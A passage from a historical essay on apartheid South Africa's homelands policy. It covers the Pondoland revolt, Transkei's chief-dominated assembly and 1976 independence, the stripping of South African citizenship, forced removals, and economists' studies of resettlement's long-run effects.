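The government then sent a commission of its own officials to hear grievances. People asked it to withdraw Bantu Authorities and the new schools, ease taxes and the pass laws, remove Botha Sigcau and give them seats in Parliament. In October the commission announced its answers at a public meeting, bypassing the tribal authorities that were supposed to represent the district. It said that Bantu Education was not inferior, and that people suffered under the pass laws because they broke them. People rejected the report at a mass meeting, stopped paying taxes and boycotted white traders in Bizana.

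In November the government declared an emergency in Transkei. According to the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated apartheid-era abuses, Proclamation R400 and the related R413 allowed police to arrest people without a warrant and hold them indefinitely. The proclamations also required official permission for gatherings of more than ten people, except church services and certain social events, and made it an offence to boycott an official meeting.

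R400 also strengthened the chiefs. Treating a chief with contempt became a crime, and a chief could order a person and their family to move elsewhere in the chief's area and have their hut destroyed. Official figures that Mbeki quotes show that 4,769 people were held in detention during 1960, of whom 2,067 were eventually tried. Courts sentenced 30 Mpondo to death within about two months in 1961. The proclamation was still in force in November 1963, when Transkei held its first election.

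Mbeki argues that the revolt had destroyed the tribal authorities in Pondoland before the army arrived. Many of their members had fled, but the government restored the authorities and kept Botha Sigcau, who became Transkei's first president in 1976. The revolt lasted longer than the earlier ones largely because Pondoland was a big, continuous area. The Transvaal reserves lay in pockets among white farms, so police could easily surround them.

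### Decentralised despotism

Mahmood Mamdani, a Ugandan political scientist, gives the best-known general account of this kind of rule in *Citizen and Subject* (1996). He argues that colonial governments had to control a large rural population with few officials. They reserved civil law and political rights mainly for white townspeople, and ruled rural Africans as subjects of "native authorities" that enforced customary law. The local chief made rules, ran the administration, collected taxes and judged disputes. Mamdani compares this fusion of powers to a clenched fist and calls the system "decentralised despotism". Each tribe had its own authority and official version of custom, so people dealt with the state as members of a tribe, and their protests often became disputes within or between tribes. He therefore sees apartheid as the typical form of colonial rule in Africa rather than an exception.

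In 1962 Douglas Ndamase, a chief from western Pondoland, objected to plans to seat every chief in Transkei's new assembly. No magistrate sat in South Africa's Parliament, he said, because an administrator "will favour those laws which favour his administration". R400 gave chiefs even more power by allowing them to banish a critic and destroy his home without a trial.

The word "despotism" describes a chief's power over his people better than it describes his relations with Pretoria. He could fine a man for insulting him, but he could not stop a cattle cull or keep his job if the minister wanted him out. Mbeki called the system a hybrid of direct and indirect rule, which is probably more accurate than "despotism" for South Africa in the 1950s, when white commissioners still supervised every level.

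Opponents of the government also appealed to custom. Many Mpondo opposed Botha Sigcau because they believed that, by custom, he was the wrong heir, and they complained that under the new councils chiefs no longer consulted people properly. The revolt became more than a tribal dispute, since its demands included seats in Parliament. Mbeki had reason to stress these national aims because they matched those of the ANC, but the list of demands put to the government's commission supports his account.

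Mamdani also gives too little weight to chiefs who had real followings. In Witzieshoek, Marico and Sekhukhuneland, the government acted against chiefs who had sided with their people or would not press them to obey, and in Sekhukhuneland people risked prison to get their chief back. Victor Poto, paramount of western Pondoland, campaigned against separate development in 1963, and his supporters won most of the elected seats. Chieftaincy outlasted apartheid, although Hammond-Tooke had predicted in 1964 that people in Transkei would find government by chiefs intolerable within four or five years. Bank and Southall found that some chiefs led their communities against forced removals in the 1980s.

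Not every chief became a government agent, but the government could remove those who did not. Albert Luthuli, chief of a small reserve in Natal, refused to leave the ANC, and the government deposed him (South African History Online, *Bantu Authorities Act of 1951*, 2012). He became the ANC's national president in 1952. Sabata Dalindyebo backed one opposition party after another in Transkei until he too lost his position. He fled the territory in 1980 and later declared his support for the ANC from Lusaka, Zambia.

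## Assemblies and cabinets without decisive power

In November 1963 people in Transkei elected members of a legislature for the first time. Most of the winners opposed separate development, the South African government's name for its policy of giving each African people its own territory and government. Three weeks later the new assembly chose a chief minister who supported the policy. The votes of the chiefs, who had seats without standing for election, decided the result. South Africa later used Transkei as the model for the other homelands.

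### What the 1963 Act handed over

The Transkei Constitution Act created a Legislative Assembly and a cabinet of six. The table combines the powers listed by Hammond-Tooke with those listed in Szeftel's *The Transkei*, a study of the territory's politics up to 1970.

| Subject | Transkei's cabinet | Pretoria |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Finance | Currency, banking, public loans, customs and excise |
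| Law and force | Justice | Police, defence, criminal justice |
| Transport and communications | Roads and works | National roads, railways, harbours, posts and telegraphs |
| Land and services | Agriculture and forestry, education | Health |
| People | Interior | Immigration, white residents of Transkei |
| Foreign relations | Nothing | Everything |
| The constitution itself | Nothing | All changes |

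The chief minister was also minister of finance, but he could not borrow abroad or set customs duties, and much of his budget came from Pretoria. The minister of justice initially had no police, because Transkei could take over police only when South Africa's own minister of justice chose to transfer them. The Act also banned any military or "quasi-military" organisation. According to the TRC, all 44 police stations initially remained under South African district commanders. Transkei got its own force in 1972, under a brigadier on loan from the South African police. In 1975 the force had 543 members, commanded by five officers, all white South Africans on loan.

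A bill also needed the signature of the State President, South Africa's head of state, before it became law. The assembly tested this when members voted almost unanimously to abolish Bantu Education in Transkei and write a new syllabus. Bantu Education was the separate school system for Africans, and many parents saw it as training for low-paid work. The opposition proposed the measure, and even Matanzima's party supported it. The State President had still not signed it when Szeftel was writing. The assembly then decided to abandon the system in practice anyway, and Pretoria could not supervise teachers in the classroom nearly as easily as it could block a statute.

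South Africa's Parliament could also amend Transkei's constitution at any time. It amended the Act in 1966 through a general law that also dealt with the location of criminal courts and pensions for local board staff (Government Gazette, 1966). That amendment added to the assembly's powers, but Parliament could have removed powers in the same way.

### How the chiefs came to have 64 seats

Hendrik Verwoerd did not plan to create self-governing African states when he introduced the Bantu Authorities Act in 1951, and he denied that it would lead to them. In 1959, when he was prime minister, his government passed the Promotion of Bantu Self-Government Act, which set up the machinery for turning reserves into self-governing homelands. He now called African self-government a moral necessity and an alternative to sharing power at the centre, but he still thought it was a long way off. In 1961,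 after the Pondoland revolt and the police killings of protesters at Sharpeville, he said that the homelands could become independent states, though "this is not what we would have preferred to see". He hoped that self-government for Transkei would give Western countries a reason to resist African and Asian pressure over South Africa's policies.

Some of Transkei's leaders wanted self-government too. In November 1961 the heir to the paramount chief of Western Pondoland asked for it by 1963, with independence soon afterwards. But Verwoerd, the prime minister, decided the timing. According to Liberal Opinion (1962), thirty chiefs and advisers went to Pretoria in December 1961 to complain about Bantu Education. To their surprise they met Verwoerd, who told them that the government was ready to grant self-government and that they should draw up a constitution.

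A committee under Kaizer Matanzima drafted the constitution. When one or two chiefs hinted that they wanted a multiracial constitution, the senior official of the Department of Bantu Administration told them that the government would not agree to it. The first proposal provided for only 30 elected members, and Verwoerd suggested 45.

In May 1962 the same official told Transkei's territorial authority that it could seat all the chiefs or none, because all chiefs were in theory equal and choosing among them would be invidious. Members had to decide in front of their own chiefs, with the 1960 emergency regulations still in force, and they voted to seat them all. In December Chief S. Majeke tried to reopen the question. He proposed electing all 109 members or, failing that, cutting the number of chiefs to 45. He warned that an elected member would be able to tell a chief to sit down because "You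 are a baby."

### Fifty-four votes to forty-nine

Chiefs held 64 of the assembly's 109 seats (59 per cent), and elected members held the other 45. A majority took 55 votes, so the chiefs could form one without any elected member if they voted together. A leader who won all 45 elected seats still needed the support of ten chiefs.

About 880,000 people registered to vote, more than half of them women, and 180 candidates stood. No formal parties existed yet, but most candidates declared for either Matanzima or Victor Poto, who wanted a multiracial Transkei inside an undivided South Africa. Poto also wanted to move the chiefs to an upper house, where they would be less exposed to party politics.

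Uys (1963), in *Chiefs and Balances*, a report for *The Spectator*, counted about 33 of the 45 elected members as supporters of Poto and 12 as supporters of Matanzima. Szeftel also gives Poto 33, while Hammond-Tooke puts the number between 35 and 38. Nobody could be certain, because there were no parties and the ballot for chief minister was secret. With 33 elected members, Poto needed 22 of the 64 chiefs to reach a majority of 55.

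The assembly elected Matanzima over Poto by 54 votes to 49. Six members voted for neither man or did not vote, so 52 votes would have been enough to win. Uys thought that about 16 chiefs supported Poto, which, with 33 elected members, accounts for his 49 votes. Hammond-Tooke's estimate of about 14 chiefs gives the same total only with his lowest figure for elected members. If Uys was right, 12 elected members and 42 chiefs voted for Matanzima. Had three of those chiefs voted for Poto instead, Poto would have won by 52 to 51.

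Majeke's second proposal might therefore have changed the result. If the assembly had included 45 chiefs instead of 64, and they had split in the same proportions, Poto would have won by two or three votes.

Uys's conclusion that more than two-thirds of the electorate had rejected apartheid is probably too simple. A January 1964 commentary hosted on South African History Online complained that the English-language press had reduced "extremely complicated issues" to a contest between multiracialism and apartheid. Szeftel notes that in many places people voted as their chief wished, if he had told them what he wanted. Some of Poto's support came from loyalty to him as a popular paramount chief, and some from anger at chiefs who had enforced cattle culls. Still, the results show little sign that Transkei's voters wanted what the government was offering.

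Even with the support of three more chiefs, Poto could not have carried out his main policy, multiracialism. The minister of Bantu administration and his representative in Transkei had both said that South Africa would never allow it as the territory's official policy. Pretoria controlled the constitution and the position of white residents, so it could have blocked the policy whoever was chief minister.

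By the next election, in 1968, Matanzima no longer depended entirely on the chiefs. His Transkei National Independence Party won 28 of the elected seats. The Democratic Party, which Poto's supporters had formed, won 14, despite getting more than 40 per cent of the vote. Matanzima had campaigned against white domination. He toured the territory with an old map, demanding the return of white farmland and towns, and told voters that his opponents preferred to remain subordinate to whites. It also helped him that some chiefs stopped Democratic Party meetings, police harassed its organisers, and Transkei's civil servants received a 35 per cent pay rise just before the vote.

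### What the cabinet could decide

In 1969 only 41,626 of the 1.58 million people in Transkei had paid jobs inside the territory, and the Transkei administration employed about 19,000 of them (46 per cent). Because other jobs were so scarce, the power to hire, promote and raise salaries gave the government something valuable to offer. But white officials on loan from Pretoria held the senior posts, and Szeftel found that they effectively ran the administration in the first years, because most of the new ministers could not.

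The chief minister also gained power over other chiefs. Before a by-election in the mid-1960s, Matanzima sent a letter telling chiefs and headmen to make sure their people supported his candidate. According to South African History Online, he wrote it as chief minister, "the man who appoints and pays chiefs and headmen". Pretoria had used that power over chiefs in the 1950s, and Matanzima could now use it for his own party.

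The homeland's leaders could move slowly on land. The betterment programme remained official policy, but many chiefs quietly shelved it because they feared reprisals. Where chiefs went ahead with it, the old conflict returned. In 1969 five people died in the Flagstaff district, in Pondoland, after an attack on chiefs and headmen who were enforcing land schemes. Babini Langa, who led the protest, was an assembly member for Matanzima's own party. The authorities detained him under Proclamation R400, the emergency law of 1960, and he lost his seat for failing to attend. After his release in 1970 he stood again as an independent and won easily, although Matanzima campaigned against him in person.

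Transkei's own government also made heavy use of detention. In 1976, just before nominations closed for the last election before independence, it detained six members of the Democratic Party, including its leader. *The Independence of Transkei*, a legal study published in 1978, reports that soon after independence the government detained nine more people, most of them apparently from the opposition.

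For a few years the assembly gave Africans a place to say in public what could put them in prison elsewhere. Opposition members moved motions against police powers, influx control and brutality by chiefs. The protection was limited, and the police used an *agent provocateur* to trap two of the most outspoken members. Szeftel nevertheless thought that Pretoria had given its critics an extra platform, because it could hardly crush its own showpiece for demanding the independence it had promised. This gave Matanzima some bargaining power. He persuaded the government to lift a banning order on Curnick Ndamse, a lecturer it had removed from his university post. Ndamse then joined the cabinet and became its most outspoken critic of white rule. But Matanzima's repeated requests to relax influx control failed, and in 1968 the government curtly rejected a motion for independence as soon as possible.

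### The same model by decree

No other homeland followed Transkei into self-government for almost a decade. Transkei's constitution had required a separate Act and long debates in Parliament. The Bantu Homelands Constitution Act of 1971 removed that step by allowing the government to grant self-government by decree. According to the TRC, Ciskei, Bophuthatswana, Lebowa, Gazankulu and Venda all had self-government by the end of 1973, and KwaZulu followed in 1977.

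Tywakadi (1978), in *The Development of the Political Party System in the Ciskei*, describes the Ciskei's system as a British-style parliament placed on top of older political institutions. Appointed chiefs could decide who governed in other homelands too, as they did in Patrick Mphephu's favour in Venda. In Transkei the chiefs gradually became more united behind the government. About two-thirds voted for Matanzima in 1963, and just before independence 72 of the 75 chiefs supported his party, though ten Mpondo chiefs had left it by March 1978.

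### What independence changed

In 1976 South Africa's Parliament passed the Status of the Transkei Act, which removed the limits on the assembly's lawmaking powers. The assembly then adopted its own constitution, and Transkei became independent on 26 October. According to *The Independence of Transkei* (1978), Transkei no longer needed the State President's signature, and could pass laws on any subject and repeal South African ones.

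It repealed several of the best-known apartheid laws, including those that segregated public facilities and residential areas. In 1977 its parliament also voted to repeal the bans on marriage and sex between people of different races. These were real changes, although some schools, clubs and hospital facilities remained whites-only.

Residents gained very little protection against their new government. The constitution promised free speech and equality before the law in its preamble but barred courts from ruling on whether an Act of Parliament was valid. R400 and its powers of detention stayed in force. Independence had removed Pretoria's veto, and nothing inside Transkei replaced it. South African History Online says that independence and Transkei's own Security Act left Sabata Dalindyebo, who had mocked the arrangement as a "fowl-run", with no protection except his rank and popularity.

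Many of the old ties with South Africa also survived. Appeals from Transkei's highest court still went to South Africa's. A corridor of South African territory separated two parts of Transkei, and in March 1977 Matanzima threatened to break off relations and begin an "armed struggle" unless South Africa handed it over. South Africa's Parliament responded the next year with legislation to make the corridor part of Natal.

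Independence did not give Transkeians the treatment that other foreigners received in South Africa. In early 1977 Transkei's ambassador to South Africa, M. Njisane, complained that officials enforcing the pass laws threw Transkei travel documents back in people's faces and said, "So you think you are independent". He said he had been wrong to expect Transkeians to have the same standing as citizens of any other independent country.

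On the day Transkei became independent, 134 states voted in the United Nations General Assembly to declare its independence invalid. The resolution called the homelands a way to preserve white minority rule and deprive Africans of their rights in South Africa. It asked governments to refuse recognition and to stop companies and individuals under their jurisdiction from dealing with Transkei.

The boycott did Transkei some harm. Its government could deal officially only with Pretoria, so it could not look elsewhere for loans or allies, and it had nobody to appeal to when South Africa broke an agreement. But recognition would have done more harm to most Black South Africans, because it would have supported Pretoria's claim that they had a country of their own and so needed no vote in South Africa. The UN's Special Committee Against Apartheid wanted the General Assembly to declare that Transkei's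 inhabitants, and everyone else Pretoria counted as its citizens, remained South African citizens with the right to help decide the future of the whole country.

Ciskei held a referendum before its independence in 1981. Its chief minister, Lennox Sebe, thought one unnecessary because the chiefs had already spoken, but a commission on independence had recommended it. According to South African History Online, 295,891 of the 299,731 people who voted, almost 99 per cent, said yes. The 503,000 registered voters made up an estimated 80 per cent of all Ciskeians. If that estimate refers to everyone who could have registered, slightly less than half of them voted for independence.

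### The government's defence

Supporters of separate development said it applied to Africans the same principle of national self-government that was then ending European empires elsewhere in Africa. J. C. B. Schoeman, a National Party MP, told the House of Assembly in March 1963 that "every racial group has the right to develop according to its own character". He argued that there was no middle way between this and full integration, in which a group would lose its identity. In this view, separation would remove a source of conflict because Africans would no longer have to pursue their political hopes in a country where whites ruled.

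Under a bill from M. D. C. de Wet Nel, the minister of Bantu administration, African officials working for South Africa in Transkei had to move to the new government's service. The opposition objected that nobody had asked the officials. De Wet Nel told the House of Assembly that it was "immoral to take the cream of the manpower" of a community for one's own use. He said the officials would be first in line for senior posts and predicted that they would soon be grateful.

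This argument had some merit. A Black civil servant might run a department in Umtata, Transkei's capital, which he could not hope to do in Pretoria. Szeftel found that some educated people who joined Matanzima's party had bitter experience of white rule and saw separation as a possible way out of it. The policy's white critics did not offer equality either. The opposition United Party wanted a "race federation" under white leadership, and one of its MPs spent much of his speech worrying that Transkei would weaken South Africa's coastal defences.

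The appeal to self-determination fails mainly because the government decided the answer in advance. It let Africans choose a separate state but not a share in the existing one, and officials ruled out even a multiracial Transkei before anyone had voted. Verwoerd said that both whites and Africans wanted separation, but he kept the policy even after the only large group of Africans he had allowed to vote on anything like it mostly chose his opponents. The government also paid the chiefs and removed those who resisted, which weakens his supporters' reply that the chiefs were the people's traditional leaders.

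The division was also very unequal. About three million whites would have political rights in 87 per cent of the country, and some eleven million Africans would have them in the rest. The government still intended to use African workers in the white part. In February 1965 Verwoerd said that "the crux of the policy of separation is political separation", which he distinguished from territorial or physical separation (Horrell 1966, *A Survey of Race Relations in South Africa 1965*). Schoeman had already said that once Transkei had its constitution, the presence of an African living in the white areas would have only "a socio-economic significance".

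Two days before De Wet Nel defended the transfer of officials, MPs debated another bill, which would tighten controls on Africans in the towns. M. J. van den Berg, for the government, told the House of Assembly that because there were now homelands, African family life should be encouraged there and limited as far as possible in white industrial areas. His model was the gold mines, which had kept workers' families away for half a century. The leader of the opposition, Sir De Villiers Graaff, responded to the bill by predicting that the homelands' main export would be labour, "and nothing else". Another opposition MP pointed out that many of the families concerned had never seen the places where the government wanted them to live.

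## Moving people and citizenship into the homelands

By the time Transkei's voters voted in 1963, Africans had lost the right to help elect any member of South Africa's Parliament. The government had removed this right in stages, and at most stages it offered them something in the reserves instead.

When Parliament took Cape Africans off the common voters' roll in 1936, it put them on a separate roll that elected three white members to the House of Assembly. Africans across the country could also help choose four white senators. These "native representatives" had too few votes to block a law, but they could question ministers and put African objections on record. The 1959 Act that prepared the way for homeland governments also repealed the 1936 law, and the last representatives left Parliament in 1960.

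| Date | What Africans lost at the centre | What the government added in the reserves |
|---|---|---|
| 1936 | The Cape vote on the common roll | A promise of more land |
| 1951 | The Natives Representative Council | Tribal authorities |
| 1959 | The white MPs and senators they had elected | Machinery for self-government |
| 1970 | Nothing immediately | A homeland citizenship for every African |
| 1976–81 | South African nationality, for people assigned to four homelands | Independence |

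In *South Africa's "Independent" Homelands*, John Dugard (1980) attributes the 1959 change of direction to pressure from abroad. The government could no longer openly defend white supremacy while European empires were breaking up, so it had to either accept a common society or find a form of apartheid that sounded like decolonisation. When Verwoerd accepted in 1961 that the homelands could become independent, he told Parliament this would mean "buying for the white man his freedom and his right to retain domination".

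### A homeland for everyone

Transkei had had its own citizenship since 1963. The Government Gazette's *Bantu Homelands Citizenship Act, 1970* (1970) extended homeland citizenship to every African in the country. People became citizens of a homeland if they were born there, lived there permanently or spoke its language. Those who met none of these conditions became citizens of a homeland if they were related to its people or associated with them through "cultural or racial background". A Tswana-speaking woman whose family had lived in Johannesburg for three generations therefore became a citizen of the Tswana homeland, even if she had never been there.

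A person could object to the homeland named on their certificate. An official would decide the objection, and the person could then appeal to the minister, whose decision was final. The Act let people dispute which homeland they belonged to, but it had no procedure for arguing that they belonged to none.

In 1970 this changed little in practice, because homeland citizens remained South African citizens "for all purposes" and kept their existing rights. Louis le Grange, a National Party MP, told the House of Assembly that the arrangement was like that of the United States, where people are citizens of both a state and the nation. The comparison leaves out voting rights, since a citizen of Missouri can vote for the American president. His other examples, such as the Philippines under American rule, were closer to the South African case, because people there owed allegiance to a government they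 could not vote for.

M. J. van den Berg, the MP who had held up the gold mines as a model for keeping families out of the cities, called the bill a step in the "emancipation" of Africans. He said a Xhosa man travelling abroad would now have a passport that named his nation instead of calling him a "Bantu". W. G. Kingwill, for the opposition, replied that Africans would have two citizenships, an economic one that would tie them permanently to South Africa and a political one that was "a citizenship of convenience". He said the number of Africans in the towns had risen from about 2 million in 1946 to 4.5 million in 1967, and he thought the government had turned to citizenship because it could not move so many people.

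Kingwill also quoted George Matanzima, a Transkei politician and brother of its chief minister. Matanzima had told Africans in Graaff-Reinet, a town in the Cape, that nobody could force them to go to Transkei, "because there is no work in the Transkei". He was trying to find jobs in South Africa for the people already living in Transkei.

Officials then penalised people who ignored the new citizenship. *Government Created Political Bodies*, a review of events in 1975 and 1976, reports that Africans in the towns could take a thirty-year lease on their homes only if they first accepted a homeland citizenship. Parents had to name a homeland when they registered a birth, and traders and professionals had to do so before they could get business premises. M. C. Botha, the minister of Bantu administration, said that people who identified with a homeland should have preference in jobs, housing, schools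 and hospitals.

Several homeland leaders objected. Hudson Ntsanwisi of Gazankulu said that Africans in the cities were permanent residents whom nobody could expel. Transkei refused to accept Xhosa-speakers in South African cities as its citizens, and for a time it seemed that its independence might leave thousands of them stateless. Botha warned that if a homeland refused citizenship in this way, South Africa would have to consider whether people from that homeland were still welcome.

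### Becoming a foreigner

South Africa's Parliament settled the dispute in its own favour with the Act that made Transkei independent. The Act took South African nationality from everyone it linked to the territory by birth, language or descent, wherever they lived, and later Acts did the same for Bophuthatswana, Venda and Ciskei. Dugard calls this the price of independence, and thinks it also ruined any chance that other governments would recognise the new states. They might have accepted a small new state that gave citizenship to its own residents, but not one that existed partly so that South Africa could take nationality from people in Soweto.

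C. P. Mulder, who had succeeded Botha as minister, told Parliament in February 1978 that the policy would end with "not one black man with South African citizenship", and that Parliament would therefore have no moral obligation to accommodate Africans politically. In another statement, which the TRC quotes, he said that eventually no Black person would qualify for section 10 rights to live in a town, because all would be aliens.

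Estimates of how many people lost their nationality range from eight million, in *Population Relocation and the Law* (Haysom and Armstrong, 1984), to nine million, in *population controls intensified*, a 1987 newsletter article. The CIA's figures for 1980 show 8.6 million people assigned to the four independent homelands. Only about 5 million people lived there, so roughly two in five of those who lost their nationality lived elsewhere.

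The government had at first set conditions for independence, including administrative capacity and economic development. It dropped them to speed up independence, according to the TRC's final report. It also disregarded advice from Ciskei's commission on independence, which wanted Ciskeians living elsewhere to be able to choose Ciskeian nationality, South African nationality or both.

Africans had no vote for Parliament in 1976, but the Supreme Court of South Africa's *Tshwete v Minister of Home Affairs* (1987) shows some of what they lost along with their nationality. Stephen Tshwete, an anti-apartheid activist, was born in Springs, near Johannesburg, in 1938. He spoke Xhosa and lived near East London, on South African land outside Ciskei. When Ciskei became independent on 4 December 1981, he became a Ciskeian by law and ceased to be a South African.

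Losing his South African citizenship made little difference to Tshwete at first, because the government exempted Ciskeians as a group from visas and residence permits. In November 1984 it withdrew his exemptions by letter. Tshwete went to court, relying on a clause in the Ciskei Act that protected residents' existing rights "except as regards citizenship". Three years later the appeal judges decided that he could go on living in South Africa without a permit, because that right came from his permanent home there. But his right to enter the country without a visa had come from his citizenship, so he had lost it. If he crossed the border, even to visit Ciskei, officials could refuse to let him back or arrest and remove him.

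The group exemption stayed in place for most people, so daily life went on much as before. But they now depended on an exemption that a minister could withdraw from one person or a whole nationality. In 1986 South Africa's Parliament passed an Act restoring citizenship to some of those who had lost it. The newsletter article reports that few people benefited and that the Act brought new restrictions on movement for residents of the four territories.

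### How many people did the state move?

The citizenship laws assigned people to homelands on paper. Over the same years the government physically moved a great many of them. The usual estimate comes from the Surplus People Project, a group of researchers who studied removals around the country and published five volumes of findings in 1983. Haysom and Armstrong list its main categories for 1960 to 1982:

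| Kind of removal | People moved |
|---|---|
| Evictions from white-owned farms | 1,129,000 |
| "Black spots" and changes to homeland boundaries | 614,000 |
| Relocation of African townships | 730,000 |
| Group Areas Act, which segregated towns by race | 834,000 |

These add up to 3.3 million. The project's widely quoted total of 3.5 million presumably includes some smaller categories. The project expected the government to move another 1.8 million people.

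The catalogue entry for *Surplus People Project Survey 1980-1981* (Platzky and Walker, 2016) lists one questionnaire for households that the state had already moved and another for households under threat of removal. Interviews like these can explain how removals happened, but they cannot produce a national count. The total of 3.5 million is a sum of estimates for the different kinds of removal, some of which were easier to count than others. When trucks cleared a whole village, there were witnesses and often official papers, whereas a farmer might evict one family at a time. South African History Online's *South Africa concedes that almost two million Black people have been relocated* (2012) records the government's much lower figure. I would treat 3.5 million only as the right order of magnitude.

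The historian Laura Evans (2019), in *Contextualising Apartheid at the End of Empire*, estimates that at least a million people, and probably many more, went to new townships in the homelands. Many writers wrongly say that the government moved 3.5 million Africans to the homelands. That figure is wrong because the Group Areas removals, which Overcoming Apartheid's *Forced Removals* puts at more than 860,000, mainly moved Coloured and Indian people from one part of a town to another.

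Farm evictions were the largest category of removals. Many African families were labour tenants, who typically worked for the farmer for six months of the year, for little or no pay, in return for grazing and a field. The government began abolishing labour tenancy district by district in the 1960s and banned it everywhere in 1979. After 1969 it issued no new licences for "squatters", families who lived on a farm without working for its owner. Official boards could also make a farmer dismiss workers they considered unnecessary, and workers who lost their jobs also lost the right to live on the farm.

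Over time farmers needed less prompting from the state to evict people. They were buying machines and merging farms, and some feared having many Africans living nearby. Haysom and Armstrong note that farmers also evicted people for being old, injured or "cheeky".

A "black spot" was land that Africans owned in an area the government wanted to be white. Richard Abel's *Bakwena ba Magopa* (1996) follows the community on one of these, Mogopa in the western Transvaal. Its members bought their first farm between 1913 and 1916 for £7,735, raised by selling cattle, and a second in 1931. By the early 1980s more than 420 families lived there. They had 332 substantial stone houses, two schools, a clinic and four churches, and they sold surplus crops to white co-operatives.

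In September 1981 the residents dismissed their headman, Jacob More, whom they accused of pocketing fines and fees. The local magistrate called a meeting at which only seven people voted for More, but later told the residents that More would "rule until he dies". In February 1982 the community learned that the government wanted to move it to a place called Pachsdraai. More formed a "planning committee" for the move, met with it in secret and did not tell residents who was on it. In November 1983 the State President ordered the people to leave and not return, and the government then removed them by force. Two years before the order, a minister had promised that there would be no more forced removals "as far as is humanly possible".

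Mogopa had what officials said the reserves lacked, including secure land, good houses and a surplus to sell, but it lay outside the boundaries drawn for the homelands.

Townships were the third main target. Where a city lay close to a homeland, officials could move its African residents across the boundary and let them commute back to work, so the city kept its workers but no longer had to count them as residents. Officials could also redraw a homeland's boundary to include an existing township, which made its people residents of the homeland without moving them.

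The homelands' share of the African population rose from 39.5 per cent in 1960 to 54 per cent in 1980, by Haysom and Armstrong's figure. If the share had stayed at its 1960 level, the homelands would have had about 2.9 million fewer people in 1980. Removals and the children of people who had moved probably account for a large part of the difference. Boundary changes account for some of it, and influx control for a share that nobody can measure.

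### What resettlement did to people

In *Long-Run Effects of Forced Resettlement*, Martin Abel (2019) studied whether the resettlement camps had affected how much people trusted one another. He matched the Surplus People Project's maps of resettlement sites with Afrobarometer public opinion surveys from 2000 to 2010. He compared people who lived at or near the old sites with people in neighbouring parts of the same homeland.

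People near the former camps were 7.7 percentage points more likely to say that most people can be trusted, an increase of 39 per cent from roughly one in five. They also trusted their relatives and neighbours more and reported 30 per cent less physical violence. The effects were at least as large among younger people, many of whom had grown up after the removals.

Abel suggests that resettlement made people more equal. Families arrived without their cattle, which had been a source of status as well as a living, and received plots of the same size next to strangers. They needed new friends to get by. The camps were also more ethnically mixed than the surrounding areas, although the homelands were supposed to keep ethnic groups apart. In the resettlement areas, but not elsewhere, trust between groups was higher where groups were more mixed.

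Abel cannot fully rule out that the sites differed from their surroundings for other reasons, or that less trusting people moved away before the surveys. He checked for selective migration, urbanisation and distance from the homeland boundary, and thinks none of them explains the result. But both of his groups lived in homelands, so the comparison does not show whether the state left people better or worse off by moving them.

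Carrillo, Charris and Iglesias (2022), in *Moved to Poverty*, come closer to answering that question. The government formally established the homelands at different dates, and people tended to arrive once their homeland existed. The economists used these dates to predict how old each migrant from a white area would have been on arrival. They compared the migrants with people of the same age born in the same homeland, to see whether the gap was wider for migrants who would have arrived as children.

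Children predicted to move at the age of nine lost about 0.55 years of schooling, or 11 per cent of the average. People who had moved in childhood were 20 per cent less likely to work as adults and earned 5.6 per cent less. There was no effect on the schooling of those who were already too old for school when their homeland was created, which makes it less likely that schooling in the two groups being compared would have diverged anyway. Children who went to places with especially poor schooling lost the most. The economists attribute about 70 per cent of the loss in education to the places themselves, and the rest to other effects of the move, such as the loss of family property.

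These results are compatible with Abel's. Removals could leave people poorer and less educated, but also more inclined to trust neighbours who had also been removed. *The Long-Run Effects of South Africa's Forced Resettlements on Employment Outcomes* adds that districts near the former homelands lost the most people to resettlement and had more adults without work in 2011. It is hard to know how much of this joblessness the removals caused, because these districts were also close to some of the poorest places in the country.

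### Jobs for people who could not leave

Evans describes a relocation programme aimed particularly at women, old people, the unemployed and people the government considered politically undesirable. The older reserves had housed the families of men the mines wanted to hire. By the late 1970s South Africans were queuing for mine jobs and farmers were replacing tenants with machines, so the homelands also held a growing number of people no employer was seeking.

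The Tomlinson Commission warned in the 1950s that the reserves could not support their people by farming alone. Its £104 million plan included factories inside the reserves, which white-owned companies would be allowed to build. Verwoerd rejected this and preferred factories on the white side of the boundary, with workers commuting daily from the homelands. The government could exempt these border factories from the minimum wages that applied in the cities.

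From the late 1960s white companies could also operate inside a homeland as agents of a state body such as the Bantu Investment Corporation (BIC), which leased the land and put up the building. According to *Government Created Political Bodies*, the main deterrent to investors, apart from politics, was a rule that they would have to sell to local owners after 25 to 30 years, and Bophuthatswana was the first homeland to relax it.

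By 1976 the BIC was offering finance for the full value of land and buildings, and tax concessions for ten years. Yet manufacturers in all the homelands employed only 24,025 Africans. The next year, Transkei alone sent 167,000 men to the mines. More than half the money that white investors had committed to the homelands' main industrial sites was going to Babelegi in Bophuthatswana, a short drive from Pretoria.

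The jobs were also expensive to create. The corporation planned to invest R24 million in 1976–77 and expected this to create 8,500 to 10,000 jobs, at R2,400 to R2,800 each. That was two and a half to three years' pay for an African gold miner at 1975 wages. One of the corporation's regional directors thought that luxury hotels and beauty salons might do more for development than factories, because they would encourage "social snobbery" and make people want to better themselves.

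In 1982 the government introduced much larger incentives, including cash payments to employers towards each worker's wages. Such subsidies encourage companies to hire many workers at low pay, as the government intended, but give them little reason to stay when the payments stop.

Far more homeland residents found work by commuting than in local factories. The CIA estimated that commuters outnumbered people with wage jobs inside the homelands by three to two. Carrillo and colleagues give a much lower figure from the 1980 census, in which only 13 per cent of employed homeland residents said they worked in a white area. The census may have counted many farmers and self-employed people whom the CIA left out, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Colin Murray called the settlements that grew up around commuting "displaced urbanisation". They were as crowded as towns and their residents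 lived on town wages, but they had few services and hardly any local jobs.

### Cheap labour or political exclusion?

Harold Wolpe and Martin Legassick argued in the 1970s that the homelands still existed to supply and control cheap labour. *Industrial Decentralisation and the Dynamics of Forced Labour in South Africa* (1979) similarly treats the removals and the border factories as two parts of one strategy for maintaining forced labour. There is good evidence for this. In almost every homeland, wages earned outside it made up more than 90 per cent of national income. The loss of nationality also gave officials more control over workers, because they could now remove them as foreigners as well as arrest them under the pass laws.

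A reserve of unemployed workers could also be useful to employers, because a man is less likely to strike if many others are waiting for his job. But this benefit shrinks as the reserve grows, and by 1980 employers had far more applicants than they could use. The state was still paying to move more people into the homelands and then paying companies to hire them, which is difficult to explain as a way to save money on wages.

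The citizenship laws are even harder to explain in this way, because the pass laws already let the government expel an unwanted worker from a town, whatever his nationality. Verwoerd and Mulder both gave a political reason for separate states, and Mulder did so openly in Parliament, where it was bound to harm the policy abroad. Dugard therefore seems right that the main purpose of independence was to leave South Africa without any Black citizens who could claim a vote.

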